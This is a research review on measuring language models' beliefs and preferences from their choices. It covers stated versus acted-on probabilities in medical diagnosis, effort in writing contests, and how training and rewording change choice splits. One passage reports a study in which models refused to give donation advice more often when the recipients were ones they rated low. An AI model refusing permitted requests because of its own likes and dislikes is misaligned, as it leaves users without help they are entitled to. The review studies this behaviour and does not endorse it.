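Researchers usually separate beliefs from values by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. Anscombe and Aumann's method, which compares bets on uncertain events with lotteries at known odds, needs this assumption. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 10% chance that her house will flood this year, and \$100 would be worth twice as much to her if it did. A researcher offers her \$100 if the house floods, or \$100 if a spinner lands on red, and adjusts the size of the red area until she has no preference. If \$100 without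 a flood has a value of 1, the flood bet is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to her, and a spinner with a chance $q$ of red is worth $q$ × (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.1$q$. The two are equal when $q$ is about 18%. A researcher who assumes that \$100 is worth the same to her either way would take 18% as her belief, which is eight points too high.

The assumption that a prize is worth the same to someone in every state of the world can also hold in two incompatible ways. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) with an example about currencies. In a simple version, a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 200 yen in another, and a trader is equally willing to bet a dollar on either state. If a dollar is worth the same to him in both states, his bets imply that he thinks each has a 50% chance. If a yen is worth the same to him in both states, the same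 bets imply that he gives the first a 67% chance and the second 33%. We can't tell from his bets alone which description is right.

*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) proposes separating beliefs from values by adding choices that the person makes under hypothetical odds. For example, a researcher tells a doctor to suppose that 20% of patients like this one are ill. If she is torn about treating such a patient, she considers leaving an ill patient untreated 4 times as bad as treating a healthy one. If she is also torn about a real patient with no stated odds, she must believe that patient has a 20% chance of being ill.

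The remedy is easy to apply to language models, because a researcher can write any odds into a prompt. Suppose a model splits 60/40 between the fall in poverty and the carbon tax. The researcher adds a sentence saying that economists put the chance of the tax cutting emissions sharply at 10%, then repeats the question with 20%, and so on up to 90%. If the 60/40 split returns at a stated chance of 30%, the model originally chose as though it believed the chance was 30%. This inference holds only if the added sentence replaces the model's belief without changing anything else, including how the model weighs the outcomes.

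### How many choices it takes

A realistic number of choices may be too few to separate beliefs from values, even when choices can separate them in principle. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measured the shortfall using simulated choosers whose true beliefs and utilities he knew. Each chooser had utilities for three outcomes. Helzner set the utility of the worst at 0 and of the best at 1, so the fit had to estimate only the utility of the middle one and how the chooser turned five numerical features of an option into beliefs about its outcome.

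The fit recovered the chooser's sensitivity well. Sensitivity is Helzner's term for precision, the inverse of the noise scale. In 50 simulated runs, the 90% intervals contained the true sensitivity 45 times. The fit provided very little information about beliefs or utilities, because choices depend only on their product. For example, a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.8 and an 80% chance of one worth 0.5 both have an expected utility of 0.4 if the other outcome is worth nothing.

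Helzner then added lotteries with stated odds. The value of such a lottery depends only on utilities, and he proved that a varied enough set of lotteries determines both the utilities and the sensitivity. He checked that his 15 lotteries were varied enough. In 100 simulated rounds, he compared a fit to 50 choices with unstated odds against a fit to 25 of those choices plus 25 between lotteries. The lotteries narrowed the interval for the utilities by about 0.8%, but the error of the estimates did not measurably change. They didn't improve the estimate of sensitivity either, whereas going from 25 to 50 choices with unstated odds cut its error by 27%.

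The result depends partly on how noisy the simulated choosers were. Their sensitivity was typically around 1, at which a chooser offered the best outcome for certain or the worst for certain picks the best only 73% of the time. The most direct question about the middle outcome offers it for certain against an even chance of the best and the worst. Near the indifference point, the share of answers choosing the middle outcome rises by only 2.5 percentage points for each 0.1 of utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and a share estimated from 25 answers is typically off by 10 percentage points. The estimated utility is then off by about 0.4, which is worse than guessing the midpoint. At a sensitivity of 20, the error near the indifference point is about 0.02.

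Language models may have a sensitivity closer to 20. Helzner centred his starting assumption for the insurance task there when he applied his method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, because choosers with a sensitivity of 1 would have picked almost at random. A researcher might therefore learn more from lotteries about real models than about Helzner's simulated choosers, particularly by choosing lotteries that bracket the indifference point. Helzner leaves such designs to future work.

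His application to real models shows a harder limit. The models chose among 30 insurance claims or 30 gambles, described by 32 features each, so the fit had to estimate 64 or 96 numbers for beliefs alone. Thirty options have only 29 independent differences in value, so no number of answers about those options could determine the beliefs. A standard calibration check would not reveal this problem, because a very wide interval can contain the truth as often as it should.

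### Keeping the values and varying the beliefs

If the researcher knows the doctor's beliefs, her cost ratio is easy to find from the belief at which she switches from waiting to treating. Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell analysed this approach, called inverse decision theory, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021). They assume that a person applies the same cost ratio to every decision, while the evidence, and so the belief, differs from case to case. The reverse design fixes the belief and raises the value of a prize.

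Laidlaw and Russell found that decisions in uncertain cases reveal the most about how a person weighs one kind of error against another. Suppose a doctor sees only patients whose chance of illness is 2% or 98%, and treats only the second group. The chance at which she starts treating could lie anywhere between, so she might consider a missed case anywhere from 1/49 as bad as a false alarm to 49 times as bad. If she leaves a patient at 18% untreated and treats one at 22%, that ratio is between 3.5 and 4.6. Laidlaw and Russell also showed that uncertain cases can still identify the ratio when the person doesn't decide perfectly.

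Even when researchers know how the evidence relates to an illness, a language model may rely on a different relation. The relation the model relies on is the one that matters, so researchers ask the model about it.

### Asking the model for its probabilities

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, built a complete procedure of this kind around four diagnoses. For heart disease and diabetes, they used data on real people, from hospital records and a US health survey respectively. For fever and colic in children, clinicians had specified how symptoms and conditions depend on one another. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

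The researchers described each patient in a few phrases and asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation they gave the same description and asked for two answers: whether the model could decide if the patient was likely to have the condition, and what it would say if it had to decide. They counted a "No" to the first question as deferring the diagnosis. The three possible responses have these expected costs:

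- diagnosing the condition: $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$
- ruling it out: $p\,c_{FN}$
- deferring: $c_{\text{defer}}$

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed case 4 and a deferral 0.5. Expected loss is lowest if the model rules the condition out when its probability $p$ is below 12.5%, diagnoses it when $p$ is above 50%, and defers in between. If the loss from deferral were above 0.8, deferring would never be the best choice. The researchers used the model's stated probabilities as $p$ and estimated the losses that best explained its decisions under a logit model. The unit of loss is arbitrary, so they report the losses from a missed case and a deferral relative to that from a false alarm.

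For several combinations of model and illness, the fitted cost of deferring was close to zero because the model almost always deferred. These decisions give little information about the other costs, and therefore about which mistake the model would rather make.

The researchers also had each model name the costs, and checked how well different sets of costs explained its decisions. Their consistency score is the percentage of decisions that match the response with the lowest expected cost, given the stated probability and the costs. The table shows this score for the costs each model named for a diagnosis in general, and for costs fitted to its decisions under four versions of the prompt.

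| Model | Costs the model named | Fitted, no extra information | Fitted, with its own probability supplied | Fitted, with a reference probability supplied | Fitted, with costs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 76.7% |
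| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 73.7% |

In most cases, the fitted costs explain the decisions much better than the named ones, as expected, because the researchers chose them to fit those decisions. A model that deferred on every patient would score 100% with a deferral cost of zero, even if it ignored the symptoms. On diabetes, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 98.6% with fitted costs and 0% with the costs it had named. The score alone can't show whether the model weighed the evidence on each patient or gave nearly the same answer to all of them.

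Yamin and colleagues conclude from the low scores in the first column that models describe their own objectives poorly. But the question asked what the relative costs "should be" in a system to support clinical decisions, so the low scores may instead mean that models, like doctors, can endorse one set of costs while their decisions follow another. Either way, the mismatch is a good reason not to treat the costs a model names as a description of its choices.

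### What changes when the prompt states a number

Giving models their own probability estimates changed their decisions considerably. They deferred less, the fitted cost of deferring rose, and GPT-5 with high reasoning went from 74.6% consistency to 100%. If the models had already been acting on these estimates, supplying them should have made no difference, since the models had worked them out from the same description.

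One explanation is that the models did not use the probability until the prompt stated it. Without it, they may have followed a looser rule, such as deferring whenever a description mentions anything serious. Another is that the models took the word "likely" literally. The researchers asked whether the patient was likely to have the condition, and at a stated probability of 30%, the literal answer is no. A model that read the question this way would say yes above 50% and no below it, and would almost never need to defer. Its decisions would fit the stated probabilities nearly perfectly, and the fitted penalties for the two errors would be equal, regardless of how the model weighed missing a sick child against treating a healthy one. A prompt that offered the actions "treat" and "do not treat" would avoid this problem.

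On either explanation, the stated probability affects more than the model's belief, which undermines the assumption behind Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's remedy. The researchers tested this assumption by predicting how much the total cost of each model's errors, under a given set of costs, would fall if a supplied probability corrected the model's belief and left its fitted costs unchanged. Across models, illnesses and sets of costs, the predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the calculation also used the costs fitted to the decisions the model made with the probability in its prompt.

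Supplying costs worked more as intended. When the researchers told the models what each error would cost, improvements correlated at 0.56 with a prediction that changed only the costs. The correlation was 0.91 when the prediction used the costs fitted after the instruction instead of the requested ones, but this is partly built in, because the fitted costs come from the decisions whose results they predict. The models usually moved towards the requested costs, though some stopped short and others went past them. The fitted cost ratios moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and most often for DeepSeek R1.

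Telling models how bad errors would be also shifted the probabilities they stated. When the researchers asked a model the same question about a patient twice, its answers typically differed by 9 to 11 percentage points. When the second version of the question included this information, the answers differed by 11 to 22 points, with the largest shifts in Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek R1. How bad it would be to miss an illness has no bearing on whether the patient has it, so a model that kept beliefs and values separate would show no extra shift.

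### Whether the stated belief could be the one acted on

The accuracy of the fitted costs depends on the accuracy of the stated probabilities. The researchers added random errors to these probabilities, shifting them by about 10% on average, and the typical cost ratio changed by at most 2.5%. Averaging five answers per patient changed the ratio by less than 2%. These checks cover a model that reports its belief unsteadily, but not one that misreports it in the same direction every time.

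Suppose a model gives a missed case four times the weight of a false alarm, so it diagnoses the condition when it believes the probability is above 20%, or odds of one to four. If its stated odds are always double the odds it acts on, it will switch at stated odds of one to two, a probability of 33%. A researcher who relies on the stated odds will infer a ratio of 2 instead of 4. If the stated odds are too high by any constant factor, the estimated ratio will be too low by the same factor.

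In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test whether the probabilities a model states could be the beliefs behind its decisions, without assuming anything about what the model values. They look for patterns that would be impossible for any expected-utility maximiser who believed those probabilities, even one whose choices include random noise or who overweights small chances.

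One such pattern involves the patient's true condition, which the model is not given. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% probability of having an illness, and thirty of them have it. If that probability captures everything the model's decisions take from the evidence, the model should diagnose the illness equally often in the thirty and in the other seventy. If it diagnoses half of those who are ill and a fifth of those who are healthy, its decisions must draw on information that the 30% leaves out. The researchers train a program to predict the model's decision from its stated probability, then measure how much adding the patient's true condition improves the predictions. They repeat the comparison with the patient's description included, in case the description explains the improvement.

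Another test compares patients with different stated probabilities of illness. As the probability rises, the model should diagnose the illness more often relative to ruling it out. A further test checks whether a belief stays the same when the decision that depends on it changes. For example, a doctor's belief that a patient has diabetes should not depend on whether she is choosing a treatment or filling in a form.

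A model can pass these tests without holding the belief it states. The researchers point out that an agent that acts at random and states random probabilities would pass the first test, since knowing the truth would not help anyone predict its actions. The model whose stated odds are always double would pass both tests, the second because doubling the odds never changes the order of any two patients. Failing these tests is therefore strong evidence that a model does not hold the stated belief, but passing them is little evidence of the belief's exact size, on which the cost ratio depends.

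In the group's later study of costs, the plain question about probability did well on these tests. Probabilities given after the models read about the costs of errors did worse for both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek R1, where knowing the patient's true condition improved predictions of the decisions by a further 2.5 to 11.3 percentage points. These probabilities did slightly better for Llama 4 Scout. The researchers sensibly used the plain probabilities for their main results, but the decisions they explain under supplied costs came from models that had read about those costs.

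### Agents that report a wall and walk into it

A model's decisions can depart further from its stated beliefs in a long task than in a one-off diagnosis. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS 20B in a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole maze, reasoned in writing and moved one cell. In three cases the researchers examined, the model moved into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported a wall in that direction.

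Three cases show that this happens but are too few to show how often. The researchers also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning, forced it to name a move, and asked it six questions about the current state of the maze. The preferred move changed 682 times, and any of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes. The preferred move went from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six answers were correct both before and after. So most changes did not come from the model correcting or losing a fact it could report.

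This measure is coarse because a belief can shift a long way without changing from right to wrong. The reports did contain some information about what the model would do. Adding them to a program that predicts when the model's preference will soon shift from a good move to a worse one raised the program's score from 0.273 to 0.334, where 1 is perfect.

To measure the mismatch, the researchers used the network's internal activity instead of its stated beliefs. They trained probes to decode the state of the maze from this activity, and inferred from the model's moves how much it valued each state. The belief–action gap is the expected value of the best move under the decoded belief, minus the expected value of the move the model made. On average, the gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 after, so reasoning brought its moves closer to the best ones under its decoded beliefs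 and inferred values. Its decoded beliefs also became less certain, with the expected gain from learning the true state, measured in the same units, rising from 0.214 to 0.314.

The researchers cannot observe the beliefs or the values directly, and a gap appears whenever either estimate is wrong. For maze states outside their training data, the probes identified the agent's exact cell 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after. The inferred values predicted 45% of the moves after reasoning, with four possible directions for each move. Some of the gap must come from these errors, as the researchers acknowledge when they describe the beliefs as decodable information and the values as inferred.

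An experiment with the model's written reasoning shows more clearly what influences its choices. The researchers pasted the opening part of its reasoning about one situation into another situation where it had chosen a different move. When forced to answer, the model gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning a probability of about 60% to 67%, against 13% to 17% for its original move. Adding one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct always changed its answer if its first choice had a probability below 70%. Because the text already in front of the model strongly affects its next move, a probability that the prompt supplies, or that the model writes just before it decides, may influence the decision in a way that the same probability stated in another conversation does not. That would also fit the results for the diagnoses.

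### Training a model to act on what it states

Developers can train a model to make choices that follow from its stated beliefs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) did this for six small models, three from Google's Gemma 4 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3.5. They drew 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education. Each case had five pairs of costs and eight ways of presenting the decision, including as an insurance policy, a bet and an early intervention.

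In one case, a student has passed none of his nine courses. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Support has the lower expected cost if the chance of dropping out is above 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 9%. The researchers first asked each model for this chance five times without mentioning costs and took the average as its belief. In a new conversation, they added the costs and asked for both a probability and a decision.

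Asking for the model's estimate both before and after it sees the costs separates two faults that can lead to the same choice. Suppose a model puts a student's chance of dropping out at 6% before it sees the costs, then chooses to support him even though the costs don't justify support at 6%. If its estimate is still 6%, it has misapplied the costs. If its estimate has risen to 20%, the costs have changed its belief, and the decision follows from the new estimate. In that second case, a researcher who had only the first estimate would wrongly conclude that the model exaggerates the cost of losing a student.

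Both faults were common before training. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. Their probabilities also moved by 0.16 to 0.24 when the costs appeared, after the researchers allowed for random variation between samples. At a threshold of 9%, a shift of that size is enough to reverse many decisions.

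The researchers trained each model on its own earlier probability and the decision that this probability and the stated costs imply. They never corrected the probability, so a model with bad estimates learned to act on them, which suits a study of coherence. Training on direct answers cut the movement in beliefs to between 0.02 and 0.12. With written reasoning, the three most successful models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of decisions that used a familiar presentation. The skill transferred well to new subjects but less well to new presentations. When the researchers held out a whole type of presentation, the models that answered directly still made the wrong decision 16% to 43% of the time.

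The prompt sets the penalties in these tests, so the results concern a model's ability to apply somebody else's values to its own beliefs. The training does not show which values the model would use if nobody supplied any. After training, a model may well act on the probability it states, but that is not evidence that it did so before.

In the last part of the study, the researchers replaced the sentence stating one or both costs with an irrelevant one of similar length, such as a statement that the support takes about 45 minutes to carry out. A model can still estimate the student's chance of dropping out, but without both costs there is no threshold for a decision. The correct response is to give the probability, name any missing cost and make no decision. When answering directly, the untrained models identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training,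 five of the six did so at least 93% of the time, and the smallest Gemma model did so 85% of the time.

When all the costs were given, models that had learned to spot missing costs made worse decisions than models trained only to decide. The researchers therefore used one model to check whether a case was complete and a second to decide the complete cases. This gave the best results for five of the six pairs, with 88% to 99% of cases handled correctly from start to finish.

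A survey of models' values, by contrast, asks for a choice between the fall in poverty and the carbon tax without saying what either is worth, because it aims to find out what values the model will supply. A model trained to point out missing information instead of answering would refuse most of the survey's questions, unless the prompt made clear that it should use its own values. A model without this training answers them, but it may be filling the gap with a cost it happens to assume for that wording. A researcher can check by asking for the model's probabilities separately, then varying the evidence about the tax over many versions of the question. If one set of values explains the choices at every level of belief, the model has supplied stable values. If the values that fit best change whenever the prompt states a probability, as they did for the diagnoses, the researcher has measured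 how the model handles that prompt.

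## Whether the size of a split predicts anything else

Someone who strongly prefers one holiday to another will work extra hours to pay for it, accept a longer flight, and give the same answer when a friend asks again next month. If a lopsided split marks a strong preference in a language model, the model should similarly put more effort into getting the option it favours, give up more for it, choose it again when the question is reworded, and act in line with that choice later. Researchers can look for these signs without first working out what the model believes.

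### What each reading predicts

Suppose a model can make an outcome more likely by writing a better essay. Each unit of effort $e$ raises the chance of the outcome by $k$, and the effort costs the model $\tfrac{1}{2}ce^2$, so each further unit costs more than the last. If the outcome is worth $\Delta U$ more to the model than whatever happens otherwise, the expected gain is

$$k e\,\Delta U - \tfrac{1}{2} c e^2,$$

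which is largest when $e = k\,\Delta U / c$. The best effort is proportional to the difference in utility, and the noise scale doesn't appear. A choice split depends on the difference in utility divided by the noise, so effort and splits agree only if the noise is much the same for every pair of outcomes.

If the size of a split measures how strongly the model prefers the winner, as the graded reading usually supposes, the model should put much more extra effort into getting the winner of a 95/5 split than the winner of a 60/40 split. If the size instead shows how sure the model is that the winner is better, the model can choose it nearly every time and still put in hardly any extra effort to get it. For example, a shopper might nearly always take the loaf that is a penny cheaper but would not cross town to save that penny.

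By contrast, a test that identified the right treatment would raise the expected utility of the patient with two possible cures from 60 to 100. Without the test, the two treatments have expected utilities of 60 and 40, so by the formula above he should work twice as hard to get the test as to get the first treatment instead of the second. A chooser who is uncertain and has a lot at stake therefore reveals both by trying to find out more. A chooser who is indifferent or has no ranking has no reason to work harder for one outcome than for the other.

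### Lopsided splits between investments

Buchanan and Foster compared the size of the split across three kinds of choice between two portfolios. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. In the first kind, one portfolio dominated the other, with a higher return and a lower risk. In the second, the portfolio with the higher return also had the higher risk. In the third, the two portfolios had equal value under the utility function fitted to the model's own choices.

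For seven open models, the researchers subtracted the network's score for "B" from its score for "A". At a temperature of 1, this difference equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing "A" over "B". They measured it with the portfolios in both orders and took half the difference between the two results, which removes any constant bias towards one letter. They then averaged the absolute values. They also counted how often a model picked the same position in both orders, which means its choice depended on position rather than on the portfolios.

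| Kind of choice | Average log-odds | Split with those log-odds | Position settled the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portfolio dominates | 6.1 | 99.8/0.2 | 0% |
| Return against risk | 4.2 | 98.5/1.5 | 14% |
| Built to be equal in value | 1.8 | 86/14 | 42% |

As a graded preference predicts, the log-odds shrink as the intended gap in value shrinks, and the choice is more robust to a change of order when the gap is larger. But in the bottom row, log-odds of 1.8 give an 86/14 split between portfolios whose fitted utilities are equal, so something the utility function leaves out must be producing lopsided splits.

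The first two rows are equally consistent with uncertainty, because when one option dominates the other, there is no doubt about which is better. Buchanan and Foster value a portfolio at $\mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$, where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\beta$ the chooser's aversion to risk. Suppose a chooser doesn't know whether her own $\beta$ is 0.003 or 0.007, both within the range they found across models. The table shows how much better the first portfolio is than the second in two choices.

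| Choice | If $\beta$ is 0.003 | If $\beta$ is 0.007 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% return and 15% deviation, or 7% and 20% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 18% return and 55% deviation, or 2% and 10% | 6.3 | −6.7 |

In the top row the first portfolio dominates, so she picks it every time, although it is only slightly better. In the bottom row her answer depends on which $\beta$ she has in mind at the time, so she may choose each portfolio half the time, even though she would lose far more by choosing wrongly there.

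A fairer test would vary the margin of dominance. As the margin narrows, the log-odds should fall towards zero if they measure value, but stay high if they measure certainty, as long as the model can tell which portfolio is better. The averages above don't separate narrow margins from wide ones. But where neither portfolio dominated, a formula in which the log-odds grow in proportion to the difference in value explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models. That favours a graded response, although Natenzon's chooser, who learns her utilities from noisy signals, would respond in roughly the same way.

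Other splits are lopsided even though the difference between the options is tiny. In an example from Lovering's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration*, a boy draws a marble from a bag with 99 red and 98 blue ones, and GPT-4o gives "red" a probability of 99.7% as the next word. The question is about chance and the model is from 2024, but the example shows that a model can be nearly certain of a word even when the options differ little. In a small company's report written with AI assistance, Alonso (2026) asked 42 models to pick one of two words with nothing at stake. They picked "sweet" over "bitter" 90.6% of the time.

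### The same trade-off with a different split

Training can also change how lopsided the splits are without changing the trade-offs a model will accept. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same, very low risk aversion, so the target for how much return each copy should demand for a given risk was the same. They set different targets for the scale, which turns a difference in value into a difference in scores. The targets were 1, 2 and 4, and the trained copies came out at 1.00, 2.00 and 3.99. A pair that splits 60/40 in the first copy would split about 69/31 in the second and 84/16 in the third. This difference is not evidence that the third copy cares four times as much about its investments.

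Written reasoning raised the scale in all four models tested with it, from 0.04 to 0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.31 to 0.61 in Qwen 3 8B, but hardly at all in Gemma 2 9B. A chooser who was unsure of her values would also become more decisive as she thought. Risk aversion also changed, nearly halving in Llama 3.1 8B and rising by about a quarter in Gemma 2 9B, so the reasoning did more than sharpen existing preferences.

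### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman tested effort directly with a writing competition in which they promised to fund an outcome the model ranked high or low. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1, MiMo V2.5 Pro and two versions of Qwen on four writing tasks, which made 28 combinations of model and task and 8,400 pairs of entries in total. Three language models judged each pair in both orders.

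The same procedure also measured the effect of other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the entry written under the first condition won, leaving out ties.

| Conditions compared | Wins for the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to try hard, no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% |

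Preferred outcomes made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations. The 95% interval for the overall figure runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any real effect is small. The appeal to try hard worked in 25 combinations, so the judges could tell better writing from worse. The researchers found no trend toward more wins with wider gaps in fitted utility.

This result is awkward for the graded reading, because outcomes from opposite ends of a ranking that fits the choices well should differ by a lot. By the formula for effort, the extra work should have been easy to see, unless $k$ is close to zero because the model doubts that its essay will affect what a sponsor funds. Harmful outcomes in the same competition, such as research on weapons, did lower the quality of the entries, which suggests that this doubt isn't the full explanation. But the researchers chose those outcomes because training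 had probably taught the models to avoid helping with them, and that reluctance could worsen an essay even if the model never estimated what the sponsor would do.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five models from two unnamed companies. They asked each model to choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients (2,556 pairs) and turned its choices into Elo ratings. In separate conversations, each model then advised a user on which of two recipients to support.

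The advice closely followed the ratings in all five models, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user had \$100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlations between rank and amount were still between 0.80 and 0.91. The researchers had not told the models to act on their preferences. However, the prompt for the paired advice said that the decision was subjective, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have encouraged the models to use their preferences.

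Asking a model which of two recipients to support is nearly the same as asking which it prefers, so a close match was likely. Asking it to divide a sum is more informative, because the amounts could show how strongly the model prefers one recipient over another. Rank correlations test only the order of the amounts. Comparing the gap in dollars with the gap in Elo rating for each pair in the same data might show whether the splits reflect preference strength.

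The models often refused to give advice, so the researchers asked again, up to a hundred times, and counted the attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when the pair included recipients they rated low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. This suggests that preferences affect refusals as well as choices, but controversy may explain part of the correlation. Three of the models appealed to neutrality in 27% to 30% of refusals about the lowest-rated quarter of recipients, compared with 1% to 2% about the highest-rated quarter. If contentious organisations tend to get low ratings, a model could refuse more often because they are contentious, even if it disliked them only slightly.

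Accuracy depended on preferences much less. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions about short passages and told the models that correct answers would send prize money to a particular recipient. Two of the five models answered slightly better when the money went to a recipient they preferred. The larger effect was a rise in accuracy from 88.9% for the least preferred recipient to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A third model tended to do worse for recipients it preferred, and the other two showed no relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, including web searches and hacking challenges, none of the five did significantly better for its favourite recipients, but that test was small and could have missed a modest effect.

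Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, come closer to linking the split with another sign of preference strength. They asked five models, the newest of them Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of a range of tasks. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks and carried out their choice. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. When it switched, the two ratings did not differ significantly. Steadier choices went with larger differences in rating, although two repetitions give only a crude estimate of the split.

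The ratings also correlated with the quality of the work (0.33 to 0.41). Some of this correlation probably reflects how feasible the tasks were, since they ranged from explaining computer code to counting from one to a billion, which no model does well even if it rates the task highly. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

### Whether models work for rewards at all

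A defender of the graded reading can reply that effort is a poor measure of preference strength. Developers train language models to do good work for whoever asks, so a model might have strong preferences that don't affect its essays, just as a conscientious surgeon operates as carefully on a patient she dislikes as on a friend. Slama and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their weak results on accuracy.

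Nahum and colleagues' results fit this reply. Telling a model that a task would earn it \$1,000 made it more likely to choose that task. During the task, however, encouraging messages of this kind improved the results of only some models, while telling a model that the work was meaningless made its results worse. A promised reward can evidently change which task a model picks without changing how well it does the task.

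The improvement from telling a model to try hard doesn't refute the reply either, because the model is following an instruction, as the surgeon might if a colleague asked her to take special care. The harmful outcomes are a more serious problem for the reply, since they changed the quality of the work without any instruction about quality. But a surgeon who never works harder for a friend might still be reluctant to perform an operation she thinks is wrong.

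The reply is plausible, but if models never convert rewards into effort, then effort can't be evidence for or against strong preferences. Researchers can test the reply by checking whether any promised reward improves a model's work. If money for the user improves the essays and a preferred outcome doesn't, the reply fails for that outcome. If nothing improves them, researchers should turn to what a model will give up. A model could choose between a short task that brings about the carbon tax and a tedious one that brings about the fall in poverty. Lengthening the tedious task until the choices split evenly would show how much extra work the model will accept for the outcome it prefers, even if it does every task as well as it can.

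### Strength as persistence

The AI researcher Daniel Paleka uses "strong" in another sense, for preferences that persist across reasonable changes of context, wording and framing. He calls preferences weak if they appear on average over many trials but flip under different conditions. Nottingham quotes this distinction in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, and doubts that utility functions are a helpful description of models, because so much depends on the state the prompt has put the model in.

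Paleka's definition and one based on utility can classify the same preference differently. The shopper prefers the cheaper loaf however the choice is worded, so her preference is strong by Paleka's definition, even though it is worth only a penny to her. A voter might care enormously about a referendum and still change sides when somebody frames it as a matter of freedom instead of safety.

The definition also combines variation within a wording and variation between wordings. One model might pick the fall in poverty 60% of the time under each of ten wordings, so its favourite stays the same. Another might pick it every time under six wordings and never under the other four, so its favourite flips with the wording. Both have a pooled split of 60/40. Researchers can tell the two models apart by reporting the share for each wording separately.

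Persistence has much the same mathematical form as the split itself. If a pair's average gap in utility is $g$, and rewording shifts it by normally distributed amounts with standard deviation $s$, the favourite stays ahead in a fraction $\Phi(g/s)$ of wordings. Like the Thurstonian fit, persistence therefore gives the gap only as a ratio, here $g/s$.

Buchanan and Foster's data show how lopsidedness and persistence correlate across models. They presented the same investments in three wordings and estimated each model's scale and risk aversion. A model with a larger scale gives more lopsided splits for the same difference in value.

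| Model | Scale, main wording | Risk aversion, lowest and highest of three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.48 | 0.0044 and 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.63 | 0.0021 and 0.0039 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.31 | 0.0031 and 0.0036 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 0.0051 and 0.0079 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.16 | 0.0032 and 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.0043 and 0.0114 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.0002 and 0.0091 |

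The most decisive model has one of the two steadiest attitudes to risk, and the two least decisive models have the least steady. The models in between don't follow a consistent order, and there are only seven models in total. Still, the pattern suggests that a lopsided split is a reasonable guide to whether a preference will hold when the prompt is reworded. It doesn't show how much the preference matters to the model, because any fixed irregularity in how a network processes a prompt will disturb small differences in score more than large ones.

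How well a preference persists also depends on which changes the researcher tries. *How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values* reports that pairwise choices look stable when researchers paraphrase the question or reorder the options, but shift when the same question comes up in a realistic use of the model. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories held, while exchange rates between outcomes moved by a factor of 2.47 at the median. On the logarithmic curves that Mazeika and colleagues use, an exchange rate is $e^{g/a}$ for a gap $g$ and slope $a$, so the gap only has to shift by $0.9a$ to produce that change. At a slope of 0.3 the shift is 0.27, which would move an even split to about 60/40 if the combined noise is 1. A change in the splits that is too small to disturb the broad ranking can therefore more than double an exchange rate.

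For someone deciding whether to deploy a model, a preference's persistence may matter more than its strength, because a preference that changes between testing and deployment is a poor guide to what the deployed model will do. Someone who wants to know how much an outcome matters to the model also needs to measure what the model would give up for it.

### Probes trained on fitted utilities

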